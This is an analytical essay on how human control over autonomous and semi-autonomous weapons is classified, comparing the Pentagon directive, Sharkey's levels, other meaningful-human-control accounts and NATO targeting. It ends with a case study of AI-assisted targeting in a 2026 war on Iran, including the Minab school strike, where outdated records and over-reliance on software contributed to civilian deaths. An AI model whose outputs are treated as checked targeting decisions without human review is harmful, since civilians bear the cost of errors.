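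The war in Ukraine has involved drones on both sides of the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, while the drones could correct their course after losing the radio link and could identify and prioritise targets with onboard image recognition. If each group consisted of the aircraft parked on one airfield, this resembles the fourth row, and the drones were semi-autonomous even where software chose which aircraft to hit. Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, seems to belong in the fifth row. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Someone who saw only the last seconds of an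 attack would struggle to tell the two kinds of drone apart.

Groups cause a further problem because they can break up. In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for them individually. A tank moving at 30 km/h can be 10 km away after 20 minutes, so the drones might have to search about 314 square kilometres, where they could also find tanks that were never part of the formation. They would then be searching an area for a type of target, much as Harpy does. It would be sensible to treat the commander's selection as expired once the drones can no longer tell which tanks belonged to the group.

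### Which loop, which setting and how much time?

People who say that a human is in the loop often don't say which loop they mean. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't contain that phrase. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already pointed this out about the 2012 version, which it said neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The official's statement could still be true of some decisions. For instance, a person orders every launch of Harpy, so a human is in the loop for that decision, but not when Harpy picks a radar.

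A single weapon can also fit several categories. Just Security's example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out an entire mission by itself, which could make it autonomous. Anduril has advertised it with an "operator on the loop", which would make it operator-supervised. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which would make it semi-autonomous in practice.

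The directive deals with this fairly well on paper. A weapon with an autonomous mode needs the senior review unless an exemption applies, and commanders must get that approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that would require the review. This approach works less well between countries. If the difference between two categories is a software setting, a foreign inspector can't tell a drone's category by looking at the airframe, and an army could change the category of thousands of drones with one update.

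A person on the loop has little control without enough time to intervene. Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with a supervised automatic mode, for attacks that leave a person too little time to respond. In a massed attack, these weapons also fire at targets the operator has had no time to check.

The directive exempts these weapons from senior review if they defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks", so it relies on supervision where supervisors have the least time. There is good reason for the exemption, because an incoming missile has nobody on board and hesitation could kill the people the weapon protects. But crewed aircraft also count as objects for this purpose, including the F/A-18 that a Patriot battery in automatic mode shot down in 2003.

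The directive's definition contains a partial time test, because operators must be able to end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. It doesn't specify how much damage is unacceptable, so it might allow a first wrong shot. Evaluators could make the test stricter by measuring how long a trained crew takes to recognise and stop a wrong launch, and comparing that with the time the weapon allows. If the crew needs 15 seconds but has only six, the weapon should count as unsupervised, even if the crew has a control for stopping it.

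### Why officials still use it

The scheme's main advantage is that officials can apply it. For most weapons, they only need to find out what happens if nobody touches the controls after activation. By contrast, specialists struggled to assign levels of automation even to a nuclear control room, and ALFUS left many of its scales undefined. The Pentagon's flowchart consists of a few yes-or-no questions, and Breaking Defense reported that it had helped turn a vague review process into a clear procedure.

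Coarse categories such as in, on and out of the loop are good enough for deciding which weapons to examine more closely, where misclassifying a few borderline cases is tolerable. They are a poor basis for deciding whether a weapon is acceptable, because a supervised air-defence gun at sea may be safer than a drone flown over a town by a pilot who approves every strike but has bad information.

Just Security therefore seems right that the definitions need an update, not a replacement. The update should make officials name the function, as in "in the loop for selecting the target", and state how many seconds a supervisor has. For homing drones, it should also say what the weapon must do when it loses the target. Breaking off the attack is the safest default. In the invented example above, breaking off every time would waste 100 drones in every 1,000 attacks, compared with 48 under strict matching,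 but no drone would strike a vehicle that the software had mistaken for the lost one.

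## How much human control should each use of a weapon require?

The American directive classifies weapons by what they can do by themselves, while other schemes grade how much control a person must keep over each use of force. The slogan of these other schemes is "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) credits the British campaign group Article 36 with introducing the phrase in a 2013 report on British policy.

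In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) trace the demand for meaningful human control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second, which explains the word "meaningful", is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, has no control in any substantial sense. Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that by April 2018 virtually all states in the CCW talks agreed that people must keep control over the use of force, and that some added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to stress that the control shouldn't be illusory. The states had not agreed on what would count as such control.

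### Sharkey's five levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons. Sharkey's answer was to shorten the kind of scale that Sheridan and Verplank had drawn up, and to make it grade the person's control instead of the machine's autonomy. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, gives a verdict on each level:

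| Level | Who does what | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
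| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

A commander or operator doesn't have meaningful control just by being at level 1. Sharkey also requires that this person:

- fully understands the target area and its context when the attack starts
- can notice and react to changes since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate
- takes an active mental part in the attack
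- has time to deliberate about the target, the need for the attack and the harm it might do by accident
- can quickly suspend or abort the attack.

The main danger at level 2 is that a hurried or distracted officer will tend to accept whatever is at the top of a ranked list.

Sharkey bases his case against a brief veto on the distinction between fast, automatic reasoning, which people use to ride a bicycle, and slow, deliberate reasoning, which they need for a diplomatic decision. Deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or time pressure easily disrupts it. An operator with a few seconds to object will mostly reason automatically, which has four drawbacks. People who reason this way settle ambiguous cases at once, without looking for another interpretation. They invent intentions, and may take men loading muckrakes onto a truck for men loading rifles. They tend to believe what a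 computer suggests. They also overlook missing evidence, so a man firing a rifle to protect his goats from a wolf looks hostile to someone who hasn't noticed the wolf.

Sharkey also makes a legal argument, which seems stronger. The law of armed conflict presumes that people are civilians when their status is in doubt. With a veto, the attack goes ahead unless someone stops it, so operators who are still in doubt when the time runs out have in effect allowed it, however long they had.

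Sharkey attributes the loss of both the Tornado and the F/A-18 to crews having to veto attacks quickly, but the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado needed its crew's approval to fire, which is level 3. The Tornado case supports Sharkey's doubts about level 3 more than the argument against a veto.

Sharkey's view of level 3 has changed more than once. Sharkey and Brehm rejected it in *Losing control of our humanity* (February 2014). A month later, Sharkey wrote that it could be acceptable with enough time for deliberation, in a summary printed in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), the report of an expert meeting in Geneva. The 2018 guidelines reject it again, citing an experiment by Mary Cummings on software for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the software's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate.

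The more lenient verdict is more sensible, because the only difference between levels 2 and 3 can be the layout of a screen. Suppose software finds 20 possible targets and an officer has ten minutes. If the software lists them all, the officer is at level 2, and if it shows them one by one with an approval button, the officer is at level 3. Either way, the officer has 30 seconds for each target. An officer who gets a single proposal and a day to check it against other sources is also at level 3. Sharkey would reject the hurried list as well, because it fails the condition about time, but then the conditions distinguish good control from bad and the level adds little.

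### Different rules for different missions

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon. They consider the Dutch government's approach too permissive, because it treats careful planning by commanders as enough and leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch. They think requiring a person to choose every target would be too strict, because it would rule out defences against incoming shells. They therefore let the required level vary but keep the purposes of human control constant.

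They derive these purposes from three common objections to autonomous weapons:

- Human control must be a fail-safe. Systems that learn from data can make bizarre mistakes that a person would easily spot, so someone must be in a position to prevent an unlawful attack.
- It must secure accountability. If a weapon chooses a target unlawfully, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each point to their limited role, and a court may find that none of them had the intent or knowledge that a crime requires.
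- It must preserve moral agency. Out of respect for human dignity, a person and not a machine should make decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

The next step is to describe the particular use of the weapon: what its mission is, where it will operate and how it works. "If-then" rules then link these facts to a required level. The default is level 1 or 2, and states may go lower only where they have agreed on an exception internationally. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest these:

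- If the targets are military objectives that planners already know about and can map with reasonable certainty, level 3 may be enough, because people made the choice during planning.
- If the weapon looks for targets as they appear, but in a structured setting, level 3 may be enough once a person has confirmed that no civilians or civilian objects are there.
- If the weapon defends a site or vehicle with people in it, level 4 may be enough.

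If the weapon loiters, learns or operates in a swarm, its behaviour is harder to predict, which always counts in favour of a higher level of human control. Level 5 is never acceptable.

They also change level 4. Sharkey's version gives a person limited time to veto, whereas theirs requires a supervisor who can override the machine's choices and abort the attack. Their version therefore covers an interceptor that its crew can still destroy in flight.

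The right level of control doesn't help much if the person can't exercise it. A treaty on these lines would therefore also require training in what the weapon can't do, and a design that lets operators understand what the weapon is doing and why.

### Four missiles and twenty seconds

Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles, shows how the rules work. Suppose four missiles appear 6 km from a warship, flying at 300 metres per second, so they will hit in 20 seconds. If an operator needs ten seconds to examine and approve each target, the gun can fire at only two of them in time, and the default rule would probably lead to deaths on board.

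Under the exception, level 4 is enough because the mission is to defend a vehicle with people in it. The gun is used on the open sea and neither loiters nor learns, so nothing about the place or the weapon requires more human control. Human control can still serve its three purposes. The operator can switch the gun off if a friendly helicopter approaches. The captain is accountable for having activated it in those surroundings. And because a missile has nobody on board, the decision whether a person lives or dies isn't left to the gun.

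However, operators mostly control when the gun is active, and have much less control over what it shoots at. Sharkey and Brehm wrote that such systems detect, evaluate and respond within seconds, so operators can hardly do more than switch them on and off. In a summary for the Geneva meeting, Sharkey still accepted that they may be tolerable against military objects, as long as they stay in predictable, uncluttered surroundings and humans monitor them constantly. Sharkey warned against expanding their role.

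Patriot shows why that warning matters. The exception specifies what the weapon protects but not what it may shoot at, so it would cover a Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode, even though such a battery killed the pilot of the F/A-18. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, examines Patriot's losses together with three airliners that air-defence crews shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Limiting the exception to targets without people on board wouldn't have saved the F/A-18, because the computer had misclassified it as a missile. It would be safer to allow level 4 only where friendly and civilian aircraft are unlikely to be. Under that rule, Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq war would have needed a higher level of control.

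The original Harpy loiters and attacks at level 5, so Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules would forbid its use even for half an hour over empty sea, where a commander could be fairly sure that any matching radar belongs to the enemy. The advantage of such a strict default is that a state wanting an exception has to justify it to others, but it also gives states that already own such weapons a reason to stay out of the treaty.

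### Informed decisions

Horowitz and Scharre start from weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, because they doubt that governments would adopt a definition that outlawed them. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and knows only what sensors and computers show. They nevertheless consider the pilot to be in control. Someone who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, firing a weapon each time, is not. They conclude that meaningful human control has three components:

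- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Good design, testing and training make their control over the weapon effective.

None of this requires a particular level. Several people can share the knowledge, for instance when one chooses a target and another drops the bomb, as long as each is accountable for their own part. A missile that nobody can call back may still be under control if its operators understand how it behaves and where it fails.

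Horowitz and Scharre object to requiring full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack, two conditions that ICRAC proposed in 2014 and Sharkey's guidelines repeat. They argue that commanders have lacked full awareness since the invention of the catapult, and that nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown rock. They are right about full awareness, and "enough" information is a more realistic standard. But a rock lands within seconds, while Harpy can search for hours. The longer the time between the last human decision and the impact, the more can change and the more it matters that someone can abort the attack. A rule could require a means of aborting the attack for any weapon that stays in the air beyond a stated number of minutes.

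### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) derives its account from a philosophical theory of responsibility. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats the weapon as part of that process and sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

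The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system would also have to respond correctly if the facts were different, so a good record isn't enough. An example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. For a weapon, one can ask whether the attack would still go ahead if there were children at the target.

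The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. No one then meets both parts of the condition, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

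On this account, having an operator approve each attack doesn't guarantee control and, in principle, isn't required for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless thought that the robots of 2018 couldn't meet the tracking condition in unstructured surroundings. They also accepted that someone can have meaningful control of a weapon and commit a crime with it, as when a commander knows that the weapon can't comply with the law but launches it anyway to gain an advantage.

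The accounts disagree about some of the test cases. The table gives the answers each account seems to imply, although the writers have not judged most of these cases themselves.

| Is there meaningful human control? | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode on the open sea | Perhaps, with constant monitoring | Yes, under the exception | Yes | Yes, if someone on board understands its limits |
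| The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado | No | The level was high enough, but training and design weren't | No, for lack of information and training | No, the software responded to the wrong features |
| Original Harpy, half an hour over empty sea | No | No | Probably | Possibly |
| An officer with 20 proposed targets, ten minutes and no other information | No | Not in substance, even at level 2 | No | Probably not |

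They largely agree about the hurried officer and the Tornado, where people made the final decision but knew too little to make it well. They disagree about Harpy, where a commander may know a lot before launch but can do nothing afterwards.

### Choosing a target or choosing an area

Sharkey's levels assume that somebody can select an individual target, but often there isn't one to select. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes attacks in which planners leave it to sensors and target profiles to determine when and where force is applied. Moyes's *Target profiles* (2019) describes the whole process, from sensing through analysis to force, as taking place without human engagement. Sharkey's levels, like the ten-level scale, leave out the limits a commander sets on area, time and target profile.

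*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the CCW talks, gives an example that makes level 5 look like the wrong label. An autonomous weapon that can't leave the grounds of an enemy headquarters resembles artillery fire at those grounds, because the whole complex is a military objective.

Officials can answer this objection by applying the levels to what the person has actually judged. If a commander could list in advance everything the weapon might strike, and has judged all of it to be a lawful target, then the commander has selected the targets and the attack belongs at level 1. An attack on the headquarters meets this test, and so does one on a column of tanks under observation. A Harpy attack meets it only if the commander knows every radar in the search area that could match the profile. That knowledge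 soon goes out of date, and the classification should end when it does.

### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Ten years later, *Human-controllable AI (2025)* still called it more a control philosophy than a specific, actionable theory. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected in the CCW talks that states interpret "human control" and related terms differently. Amoroso and Tamburrini, however, argue that the ambiguity has been constructive because it gave states with different positions a common language. Such ambiguity helps states start negotiations, but it doesn't help them reach a final agreement.

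A vague phrase like "meaningful human control" can still be usable, since commanders already apply vague words in the law of armed conflict, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions. Detailed rules can also narrow the phrase, although some of the vagueness then moves into the rules' own words, such as "structured". Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to make the tracking and tracing account easier for designers to apply. The account is hard to apply because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify whose reasons a system must track. Two officials could therefore agree on exactly how a weapon behaves and still disagree on whether it meets the tracking condition.

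Horowitz and Scharre point out that supporters of the phrase also disagree about its purpose. Some see it as a way to ensure that armed forces obey existing law. Others want a new rule that could make a weapon illegal even if it complied with all the existing ones. If using a weapon never violated the law, it would hardly need a human fail-safe, and there would be no crimes for anyone to answer for. Of Amoroso and Tamburrini's three purposes, only moral agency would still be a reason to object to it, so the case for a new rule depends heavily on the argument from human dignity.

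Some critics would drop the phrase "meaningful human control". CNA (2018), an American research organisation, recommends that the CCW talks focus on outcomes instead of processes such as human control. Outcomes are what matter to civilians, but they are known only after a strike and are hard to verify in a war. A state can check beforehand whether operators have enough time and information. *Meaningful Human Command (2026)* proposes "command" as a replacement. It argues that control conflicts with autonomy even among people, because a good commander delegates to subordinates and doesn't direct their every move. But a subordinate, unlike a drone, understands the purpose of an order and can be tried for a massacre. The conflict also depends on defining control narrowly, as direct oversight and intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition leaves room for delegation.

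### Control without judgment, and judgment without control

The United States objects to more than vagueness. It argues that an operator could have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little or no judgment, if they only press a button by reflex to approve what the system recommends. Taking control away can also serve people's intentions. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. The US therefore argues that control is a useful means but should not be an end in itself. Firlej and Taeihagh add that American officials find the word "control" too restrictive because it may suggest that a weapon depends on constant human input.

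The American argument against meaningful human control uses the example of an operator who presses a button by reflex. Roff and Moyes, and also Horowitz and Scharre, use much the same example to show what meaningful human control excludes. Both sides agree that this operator's approval is worth little, but they differ over what to call the missing element. The American argument succeeds against a law that requires only an approval button, but not against accounts that also require information, time and training.

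Judgment without control is the more serious problem. Suppose a commander studies an area carefully, rightly judges an attack lawful and launches a Harpy to search the area for four hours. After an hour, a hospital ship arrives with a radar that matches the target profile. The commander may learn of this at once and correctly judge that the attack must stop, but can't stop it. A rule needs to require both judgment and control, because without control even a good decision may not determine what happens.

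American policy does include some control without calling it control. The same working paper says a strike can count as unintended if a ceasefire comes between its authorisation and the attack. The directive's rule on attacks that overrun their intended time is another example.

The two sides also differ on accountability. The US denies that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, because machines aren't moral agents and people remain responsible for their decisions to use force. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that a criminal court needs proof of a guilty state of mind. These claims can both be true. A commander is responsible for the launch, but if the launch was reasonable and the weapon then attacks a school bus, there may be no later human decision for a court to examine. The more choices the weapon makes after launch, the less convincing it is to call the strike an accident,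 like one caused by a bomb's broken fin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to work before the strike, by ensuring that somebody who knows the weapon's limits also feels responsible for preventing it.

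## Where is control when many people and machines share a decision?

Most schemes for grading human control are built around one commander or operator dealing with one machine. A planned strike involves far more people, as well as databases and planning software. Analysts may have picked the target months earlier from information that others collected, and the officer who launches the missile may know little more than the target's coordinates. To find out who controls such a strike, one has to look at the organisation as well as the weapon.

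### Why the Defense Science Board gave up on levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. The task force behind it wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, and thought levels were getting in the way. It had reviewed many studies of levels that the Pentagon paid for, and concluded that they didn't help designers much.

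One objection was that levels draw attention to the computer and away from the people who work with it. Planners had treated each level of Sheridan's scale as a goal and tried to build machines that reached the next one, without asking which mix of people and machines would do the job best. The resulting systems were often brittle, working well in expected conditions but needing extra people in any others. For example, demand for round-the-clock drone patrols grew from an expected 20 at a time to 85, and a single patrol could take 170 people to support.

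The other objection was that a system can be at several levels at once. A drone may fly between waypoints by itself while one person steers its camera and another decides how to respond to what it shows, and any of this can change a few minutes later. According to the Board, Sheridan's levels were meant as a vocabulary for describing such moments, but planners had wrongly turned them into permanent labels for vehicles.

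These objections, like the airlines' experience with cockpit levels, are reasons not to label a whole vehicle, but they are hardly reasons to reject a rule that a person must approve each target. The Board was also advising people who design and buy equipment, who can make do with a better question, whereas a lawyer needs a dividing line.

The Board proposed looking at each system in three ways instead of using levels. The first is by echelon, or rank of user. An operator controls one vehicle and its sensors, a team leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the wider situation and assigns forces. The second is by phase of the mission, because software might plan a route before take-off, hand over to a pilot near the target, and sort the images on the way home. The third is by the five trade-offs the Board listed. The examples in the last column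 are invented.

| Trade-off | What can go wrong | Example in a bombing campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance or resilience | The system fails in unfamiliar conditions | Software that recognises the enemy's lorries misses a new model |
| Efficiency or thoroughness | People stay locked into a wrong plan | Planners reuse an old target list without checking it |
| Central or distributed decisions | Coordination costs too much | Every unit waits for headquarters to answer |
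| Local or global view | Too much data slows decisions | A commander receives video from 30 drones |
| Short-term or long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down | Analysts rush to meet today's quota and leave tomorrow's list out of date |

Looking at echelons was the most useful of these ideas for policy. In 2012 the armed forces used autonomy mainly at the lowest echelon, to fly vehicles and point sensors. Commanders still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, and the Board recommended software to help them do it. Such software has since arrived. But the framework has no ranks or thresholds, so a government can't use it to decide how much thoroughness is enough.

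### Following one strike from objective to assessment

NATO's targeting doctrine divides the work behind a strike into six phases. Suppose the alliance is at war and wants to destroy an ammunition depot with a cruise missile fired from a ship.

| Phase | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Member governments, then the force commander | To cut the enemy's supply of shells, and that depots are a permissible kind of target |
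| 2. Target development | Analysts and targeting staff with legal advisers, then the commander, who approves the list | That this building is a depot, that attacking it is lawful, and how urgent it is |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons specialists | Which weapon would destroy it, and how much civilian harm to expect |
| 4. Decision and assignment | The force commander | To go ahead, and which forces will do it |
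| 5. Planning and execution | The ship's captain and crew | The missile's route, the final checks and the moment of launch |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts and the commander's staff | Whether the missile destroyed the depot, what else it hit, and whether to strike again |

In practice the phases overlap, and staff squeeze them into hours or minutes when a target appears suddenly. Because the ships and aircraft belong to member states, a government can also refuse to let its forces take part in a particular strike.

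By the time the missile leaves the ship, people have completed four of the phases and most of the fifth. They have set the goal, identified the target, chosen the weapon and accepted an estimate of civilian harm. In the interview *What degree of human involvement should there be* (Sauer and Scharre, 2021), Scharre describes a cruise missile strike in much the same way and adds that the person who presses the button may not be the commander who authorises the launch. The person pressing the button is literally in the loop and may be able to refuse, but has little information for deciding whether to do so.

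A decision can also go out of date. Suppose analysts identify the depot in March, a lawyer reviews it in April, the commander approves it in June and the ship fires in September. If refugees move into the building in August, the missile kills them even though the analysts, the lawyer and the commander all decided correctly on the facts they had. Somebody has to check the building again shortly before the launch and be able to stop it. It would help if each approval included the date of the information behind it.

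Software can contribute in every phase after the first. It can search images for depots, estimate the blast, match weapons to targets, plan the route, and compare pictures from before and after the strike. The four-stage model would need separate ratings for each phase. Sauer also points out that the sensor and the weapon may be on different platforms. This makes it harder to say what "the system" is, a problem that the UN text on autonomous weapons addresses for networked components.

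### Stepping in, or arranging things beforehand

Most control over the cruise missile is what Firlej and Taeihagh call indirect. Direct control means acting on a system while it runs. A person may operate it continuously, or watch it and override it when necessary, on the spot or from a distance. Indirect control means shaping in advance what the system will do, through design, testing and legal review. It works to the extent that people have good reason to trust the system to behave predictably. In Firlej and Taeihagh's account, indirect control also includes ethical rules that developers build into a machine, such as rules on what a car should do when it can't avoid a crash.

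They used the distinction to compare American policy on weapons and on cars from 2012 to 2018. The Pentagon asked for both kinds of control. Weapons had to be tested, and if an attack ran too long, the weapon had to break it off or consult an operator. But the Pentagon gave no guidance on when an operator should override a weapon. In cases of urgent military need, officials could also waive the testing and intervention requirements, so only the legal review was always required.

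In 2018 the Department of Transportation said that federal rules would "no longer assume" that a driver is human. Among the states, Illinois and Connecticut required a licensed driver who was ready to take over, California allowed an empty car if a remote operator monitored it over a two-way link, and Florida required no driver. Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that the states cared mainly about safety and regarded the human driver as a temporary backup. Yet the states set no minimum test of whether a car's software could recognise pedestrians and traffic signals.

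The difference between the two policies can be defended. People want control of a car mostly because they want to arrive safely, so they lose little by giving up control if the car drives better on its own. An attack also requires someone to judge whether its purpose justifies the expected harm to civilians, and that can't be judged from the weapon's reliability.

The indirect control that Firlej and Taeihagh describe is control over the machine. For a planned strike, the armed forces also need indirect control over their own information, which the typology leaves out. Even a perfectly reliable missile will hit whatever coordinates it receives, so there must be rules on who updates a target's record, how old the record may be, and what happens when someone doubts it.

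### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows why these rules matter. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines surveillance and intelligence data and helps commanders plan attacks. The system was already in wide use. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands.

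*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. In NATO's terms, these tasks belong to the second and third phases.

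Maven also uses other companies' software. Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports, citing a government legal brief, that the Pentagon used a second language model, Grok, in the same project. The people who approve a target may therefore be relying on programs from several companies that each know only their own part.

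A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. It is tempting to conclude that each target got 86 seconds of human attention, but the figure is only the average interval between targets. How long people can spend on each one depends on how many of them are working at once. If all the checking happened on the day itself, it would take this many people:

| Time spent checking each target | People checking at any moment | People needed for three eight-hour shifts |
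|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 1 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 7 | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 63 |
| 4 hours | 167 | 501 |

Spending half an hour on each target would therefore have required about 60 people, which a large military can easily supply, but spending four hours on each would have been much harder.

Most of the checking can also happen earlier. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. If they added 500 in four weeks, with 20 analysts working eight hours every day, each new target could have had about nine hours of work. An older target might have had a month of work when analysts first identified it, and none since.

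So the fastest day wasn't necessarily the day with the poorest checking. Over the rest of the first month, the pace fell to about 410 targets a day, or one every three and a half minutes. But by then planners had probably used up many of their best-prepared targets, and staff don't have years to prepare the targets they find during a war. O'Connor cites a report that by July the American commander had told Washington the list was mostly exhausted.

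Outside experts nevertheless suspect that the checking was too hurried. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence and make sure the targets were legitimate. *AI at war in Iran* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, quotes RUSI's Noah Sylvia as saying that the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly. They may well be right, but the 86 seconds don't prove it. To prove it, we would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they spent, and how recent their information was.

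### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182.

By 11 March a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible, and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, attributes the strike to a "targeting error". Sources cited in Egypt Independent said the military had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, writes that the site had changed but the intelligence record hadn't been updated, and the error then passed through the rest of the process.

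It is less clear why nobody caught the error, and the explanations in the press point to different people. The New York Times notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency had long paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, which may be why a record about a naval base became outdated. The New Arab reports in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* that three sources told CNN staff had repeatedly received warnings to re-verify old intelligence and disregarded them for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform itself contained alerts.

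Other explanations involve staffing and software. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's investigation found that AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike, alongside old intelligence. The headline of Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, mentions only AI. But the Bloomberg investigation it summarises also listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts, and described the problem with AI as over-reliance on it.

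These explanations are compatible, and each suggests something different that could have saved the school:

| Explanation | Who could have acted | What could have prevented the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | The agencies that maintain target records | A recent image of the site |
| Ignored warnings | Those who prepared and approved the target | A new check before approval |
| Staffing cuts | The Pentagon's leadership | Enough people to do the checks |
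| Over-reliance on AI | Users of the software and those who wrote their procedures | Comparing its output with an independent source |
| Faulty software | The developers and those who tested it | Correcting the fault |

Palantir rejects the last of these, saying there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. This doesn't contradict the finding of over-reliance, because a program that accurately passes on an outdated record is working as designed, but officers still rely on it too much if they treat its output as already checked. Palantir's answer leaves open whether a better design would have held the target back. Outsiders also can't easily assess a statement about evidence that the government hasn't released.

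The Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school in Iran had been hit. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported that the investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. Investigators submitted their findings to the regional command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent explained the delay since then by saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon still hadn't published them by 26 November.

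Without the findings, the public can't tell whether software proposed the school as a target, who saw the warnings, or how long anyone spent on the decision. Even a supplier may not know. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, though he said a human makes the final decision.

If people approved the target, as Amodei's description implies, most of the taxonomies would class the strike as under human control. On the ten-level scale, the software would have been at level 5 at most. The missile, reportedly a Tomahawk, attacks a target that people have selected, so the Pentagon's directive would treat it as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop. On Sharkey's scale, the strike could have been at level 1 or 2, although it would not have met the condition that the commander understands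 the target area.

The Defense Science Board's framework does better. Its focus on mission phases leads back to the upkeep of the record, long before the missile was launched. Its trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness also fits closely, because one of the warning signs the Board had listed was following a plan that doesn't match the current situation. But it is a design framework, so it doesn't oblige anyone to stop when that sign appears.

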